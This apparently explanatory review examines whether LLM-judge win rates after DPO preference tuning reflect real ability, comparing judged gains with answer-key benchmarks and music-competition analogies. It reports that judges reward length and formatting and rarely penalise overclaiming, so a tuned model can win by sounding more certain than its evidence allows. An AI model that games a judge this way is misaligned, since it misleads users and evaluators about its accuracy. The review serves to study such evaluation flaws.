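Every before-and-after pair in the opening table starts from an open model with 7 to 70 billion parameters, released in 2024 or earlier. Developers have since replaced these models many times. The judges are versions of GPT-4 Turbo from 2023 and 2024. Geng and colleagues' paper appeared in July 2025 but used the same generation of models. The Llama 4 case is based on human votes.

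The general pattern may well hold for newer models, because DPO and its variants still train on the same kind of pairs. The size of the correction is less likely to carry over. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in their 21 newer judges, while most of Soumik's judges strongly preferred markdown. If both results hold, repeating the TÜLU 2 experiment with a current judge would probably give a smaller correction for length and a larger one for formatting.

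## Do the surviving wins show up in tests without a judge?

A win that survives a length correction is still a judge's verdict, and it could reflect either better content or another of the judge's preferences, because the correction adjusts only for features that someone thought to measure. Telling these apart takes evidence from outside the judging. That evidence is hard to find because a judge's verdict can influence later outcomes.

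### Careers that began with a lucky draw

Pianists who place high in the Queen Elisabeth Competition tend to have better careers. This could be because the jury recognises talent, or because the high placing itself helps their careers. Ginsburgh and van Ours (2003), in *Expert opinion and compensation*, separated the two explanations by using the randomly drawn running order, which favours later players. Ginsburgh and Weyers (2013), in *Nominees, winners, and losers*, report that in the 11 contests from 1952 to 1991, four of the 22 finalists who played on the first evening finished in the top four, compared with 11 of the 22 who played on the fifth.

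*Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts* (Ginsburgh, 2003) estimates that each higher place in a piano competition added 2.35 points to a pianist's later score from music critics. Twelve critics each gave up to four points, so the maximum was 48. The estimate uses the draw for playing order, which affected where pianists placed but can't have favoured talent. For example, if pianists who drew the opening slot finished three places lower on average and later scored seven points less with critics, the lost places must account for the lost points, at about 2.3 points per place. Higher places also got pianists into more record catalogues.

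The estimate is a little less reliable than one based on a lottery alone, because the analysis also used gender to predict rank. If women had worse careers for other reasons, the method would wrongly attribute the difference to their lower placings.

Career success therefore can't show that the jury was right, because a high rank would help a pianist's career even if the jury was wrong. Ginsburgh goes further and concludes that the jury probably didn't rank the finalists by talent, but the draw doesn't establish that. It shows that luck moved some pianists up or down, and the jury may still have recognised talent in the rest of its ranking.

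Later opinion has a similar problem. Ginsburgh and Weyers checked 66 years of Oscars against 15 lists of the best films, most of them compiled in the late 1990s. In 31 of those years (47%), another nominee appeared on more lists than the winner. A random choice among five nominees would miss the most-listed film about 80% of the time, or slightly less with ties, so the Academy did better than chance, although Ginsburgh and Weyers treat the result as a failure. The evidence is still uncertain, since an Oscar may help a film get onto the lists.

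Another test is whether winners go on to win later competitions. In *Do Experts and Laypersons Differ?*, Asmat, Borowiecki and Law (2023) studied 370 music competitions in which the audience also gave a prize. The jury and the audience chose the same finalist 38% of the time, about twice what chance would produce with five or six finalists. Winners of the audience prize were 4.5 to 6.5 percentage points more likely than other finalists to win a later competition, though this result was only marginally significant. Winning the jury's first prize didn't predict later wins. This may be because the best first-prize winners stopped competing, though the researchers found no clear sign of it. Later competitions also have juries, so this test measures whether a verdict predicts other juries' verdicts.

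A model at the top of a leaderboard may likewise attract users and imitators because of its position, so its later popularity is weak evidence that the judge ranked it correctly.

### Checking a judge against people who share its tastes

Researchers usually check a model judge by measuring its agreement with human judgments, so the check is only as good as those judgments. The definition of what is being rated can also change between studies, as Chehbouni and colleagues show for SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries. Its creators asked people to rate fluency from 1 to 5, defining it as good grammar and well-written sentences. Later studies validated model judges against those ratings but used other scales, and one gave the judge no definition of fluency.

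People and model judges can also agree on average while disagreeing about facts. Cong and colleagues looked for SummEval ratings that their Rasch model predicted poorly, a sign that judges were unsure or inconsistent. Where people had this trouble was only weakly correlated with where model judges did (0.145). The gap was largest for factual consistency with the original article, where 74.7% of cases counted as hard for the model judges and 50.8% for the people, each compared with the group's own median.

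*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a judge could reproduce human preferences without understanding the answers. It trained simple predictors on the labels in public datasets, using only features such as length, punctuation, formatting and short strings of characters. The predictors chose the preferred answer in 54.7% of pairs in RM-Bench, 62.4% in both versions of RewardBench, and 67.4% in the human votes from MT-Bench, where chance would give 50%. The paper's headline range of 55% to 67% refers to five datasets but comes from only four, because the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single answers.

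Chen and colleagues propose judging a dataset by its validation power, which is the human level of agreement minus the level that such blind rules reach. In Zheng and colleagues' study, people agreed with each other in 81% of MT-Bench comparisons without ties. That is 31 points above a coin toss but only about 14 points above the 67% that blind rules reach, and a judge can gain those 14 points only by reading for content.

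The 67.4% doesn't prove that people vote for style. Good answers may simply be longer, and strings of characters can reveal which model wrote an answer. Since the models in MT-Bench differ greatly in strength, a predictor that used those strings to identify a strong model would often be right. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a human preference for length from a flaw in their explanation of why datasets leak.

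A length correction can introduce a new bias. RewardBench limited the length of the preferred answers so that a judge couldn't succeed by choosing the longer one. As a result, always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time.

### Judged rankings and answer keys

Tests with answer keys avoid both problems, because nobody's taste affects the score once the key exists. Feuer and colleagues compared the rankings of eight leading models on two collections of such tests, LiveBench and HELM, and on two measures of preference.

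| Benchmarks compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM (answer keys) | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena (preferences) | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

The model judge's scores correlated more strongly with human votes than with either answer key, and the votes correlated more strongly with the keys than the judge's scores did. If the judge tracked ability only through tastes it shares with the voters, its correlation with LiveBench should be about 0.81 × 0.65 = 0.53, and the actual figure is 0.51. The same calculation gives 0.55 for HELM, where the actual figure is 0.40. On these numbers, the judge's scores added no information about ability beyond what the human votes contained.

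Eight models are very few for such a conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.81 runs from about 0.25 to 0.96, and the one for 0.40 runs from about −0.42 to 0.86. All eight were also strong models, and correlations tend to be lower when models are close in ability. Arena-Hard also has an advantage in matching Chatbot Arena because its questions come from there.

### What preference tuning did to 8B models

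To measure what preference tuning changes, which correlations between finished models don't show, Feuer and colleagues tested three versions of Llama 3 8B before and after DPO. Each version had been fine-tuned on a different dataset. For the tests, they assembled SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing benchmarks and has 152,380 items, all with answer keys. They grouped the items into world knowledge, instruction following and safety.

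| Fine-tuning data | World knowledge (±0.5) | Instruction following (±3.4 to 3.6) | Safety (±0.3) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

After tuning, the judged score rose in all three comparisons, by 8.1, 22.8 and 4.6 points, while world knowledge fell by 1.0, 1.8 and 1.8 points. If the errors before and after tuning are independent, all three drops in world knowledge exceed the roughly 0.7 points needed to be meaningful. The threshold for instruction following is about five points, so the changes of +0.7, +1.9 and −2.0 could all be chance. The real thresholds are probably somewhat lower, because both versions of a model answered the same questions.

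Safety was the only area where a judged win came with a large gain on a test scored with an answer key. Magpie's model improved by 5.0 points, though it started well behind the others and finished at about their level. The other two models gained 0.6 and 0.4 points, close to the threshold of 0.4.

The size of a judged gain didn't predict the size of the safety gain. DPO multiplied the odds of winning on Arena-Hard by about 3.1 for both Tulu and Magpie, but one gained 0.4 points on safety and the other 5.0.

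The judge does even worse in a comparison across the rows. Magpie with DPO has the highest Arena-Hard score in the table, and Tulu without DPO has the lowest. Yet Tulu without DPO did better on all three answer-key measures: 25.5 against 21.8 for knowledge, 43.8 against 38.5 for instructions and 50.6 against 48.9 for safety. Feuer and colleagues propose that a model is better aligned if it does better on all three. By that standard, the judge gave the less aligned model a much higher score.

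They found a similar split at the fine-tuning stage. Models trained on more data had better answer-key scores, but Arena-Hard scores didn't follow this pattern. Some other preference-tuning methods did better than DPO, notably ORPO, but none improved on the fine-tuned model without getting worse in some way.

### How far the result reaches

All three models had 8 billion parameters, and all the preference data came from UltraFeedback. Larger models may lose less. Feuer and colleagues mention earlier work by Bai and others, who found a loss of knowledge only in small models. The tuned model might also become more accurate if it were trained on preference pairs in which the preferred answers won because they were correct.

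World knowledge is also a poor measure of honesty. A model that answers few questions correctly but admits when it has no answer is more honest than one that answers more correctly and bluffs on the rest, even if, as Feuer and colleagues argue, a model can't give true answers without the relevant knowledge. A test that counts only correct answers gives no credit for admitting ignorance, so part of the lost score could reflect greater caution.

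The Arena-Hard scores have no correction for length or style, so the table overstates the wins that need explaining. In the TÜLU 2 tests, when the judge compared answers of similar length, 53% to 67% of the judged gain survived, measured in log-odds. If the same share of Magpie's gain survived, its score would rise from 18.0 to between 29 and 32, instead of to 40.8. That would still be a large win, with no matching gain in knowledge and no clear gain in following instructions.

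The remaining objection, which is harder to answer with more data, is that people want explanations they can follow, sensible advice and prose suited to the occasion, and a multiple-choice exam measures none of these. A model that scores higher with judges but not on tests with answer keys may really have improved in these qualities, or the judges may favor a certain kind of answer. Either way, the results undermine the claims of better reasoning or accuracy that some papers base on win rates alone.

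### Two later comparisons

*Does the same trade appear with other methods and newer models?* The evidence is thin, and the two most relevant comparisons support different answers. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) introduces MMPO and compares it with DPO on three models of 135 million to about a billion parameters. DPO got the highest single win rate on AlpacaEval 2 when β, the scaling constant in its formula, was 0.01. A low β lets training move the model further from its starting point. At that setting, DPO scored 1.5% lower than MMPO on LM Harness, a collection of tests with answer keys. Choosing the setting with the best win rate can therefore mean giving up some measured ability, but because both models were tuned, the comparison doesn't show that DPO left the model worse than it started.

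*Sequent-Prover* (2026) reports a clear gain without that drawback. It trains models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to solve logic problems in a form that software can check. At every size, DPO produced a higher rate of verified correct answers than supervised fine-tuning. Most of the improvement was in reliability. The untuned 4B model solved 4,660 problems on all four attempts. After supervised fine-tuning, it still solved 94.2% of those problems on all four attempts, compared with 96.5% after DPO.

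DPO added few new solutions. Both 4B versions solved 7,213 problems at least once. Only the DPO version solved another 25, and only the fine-tuned version solved another 8. The counts of problems solved by only one version were 13 and 8 for the 9B models, and 7 and 0 for the 27B models, with DPO first.

Preference tuning can therefore produce gains that don't depend on a judge's taste, at least on problems with checkable answers. Neither comparison shows whether a higher chatbot win rate comes with such gains in a current large model. Testing that would require corrected win rates and answer-key scores from before and after the same tuning.

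### Small edits with a known right answer

Researchers can create cases with a known right verdict even where no answer key exists. Chen and colleagues did this for scientific overclaiming. They edited sentences to make a claim either broader, for instance by applying a result to a wider population, or sound more certain, for instance by removing a hedge such as "may". Three people compared each original with its edited version without knowing which was which, and an edit counted only if most of them agreed that it changed the claim as intended. Other edits changed only the formatting, tone or word order.

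The seven model judges graded the sentences, and the researchers set each judge's threshold so that at least 90% of the harmless edits left its verdict unchanged. On average, the judges kept their verdicts for 94.5% of harmless edits but changed them for only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 56.1% of those edits. Most of the seven were small or inexpensive models, so stronger judges might do better. The paper also warrants some caution because its abstract reports a result about prompting for accuracy that the main text lists as not yet measured.

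Judges like these would pass the usual bias tests, because formatting and tone rarely change their verdicts. But these judges noticed a missing hedge only 21.0% of the time, and a strengthened quantifier, such as "most" in place of "some", 44.5% of the time. A model tuned on their verdicts would face little penalty for sounding more certain than its evidence allows.
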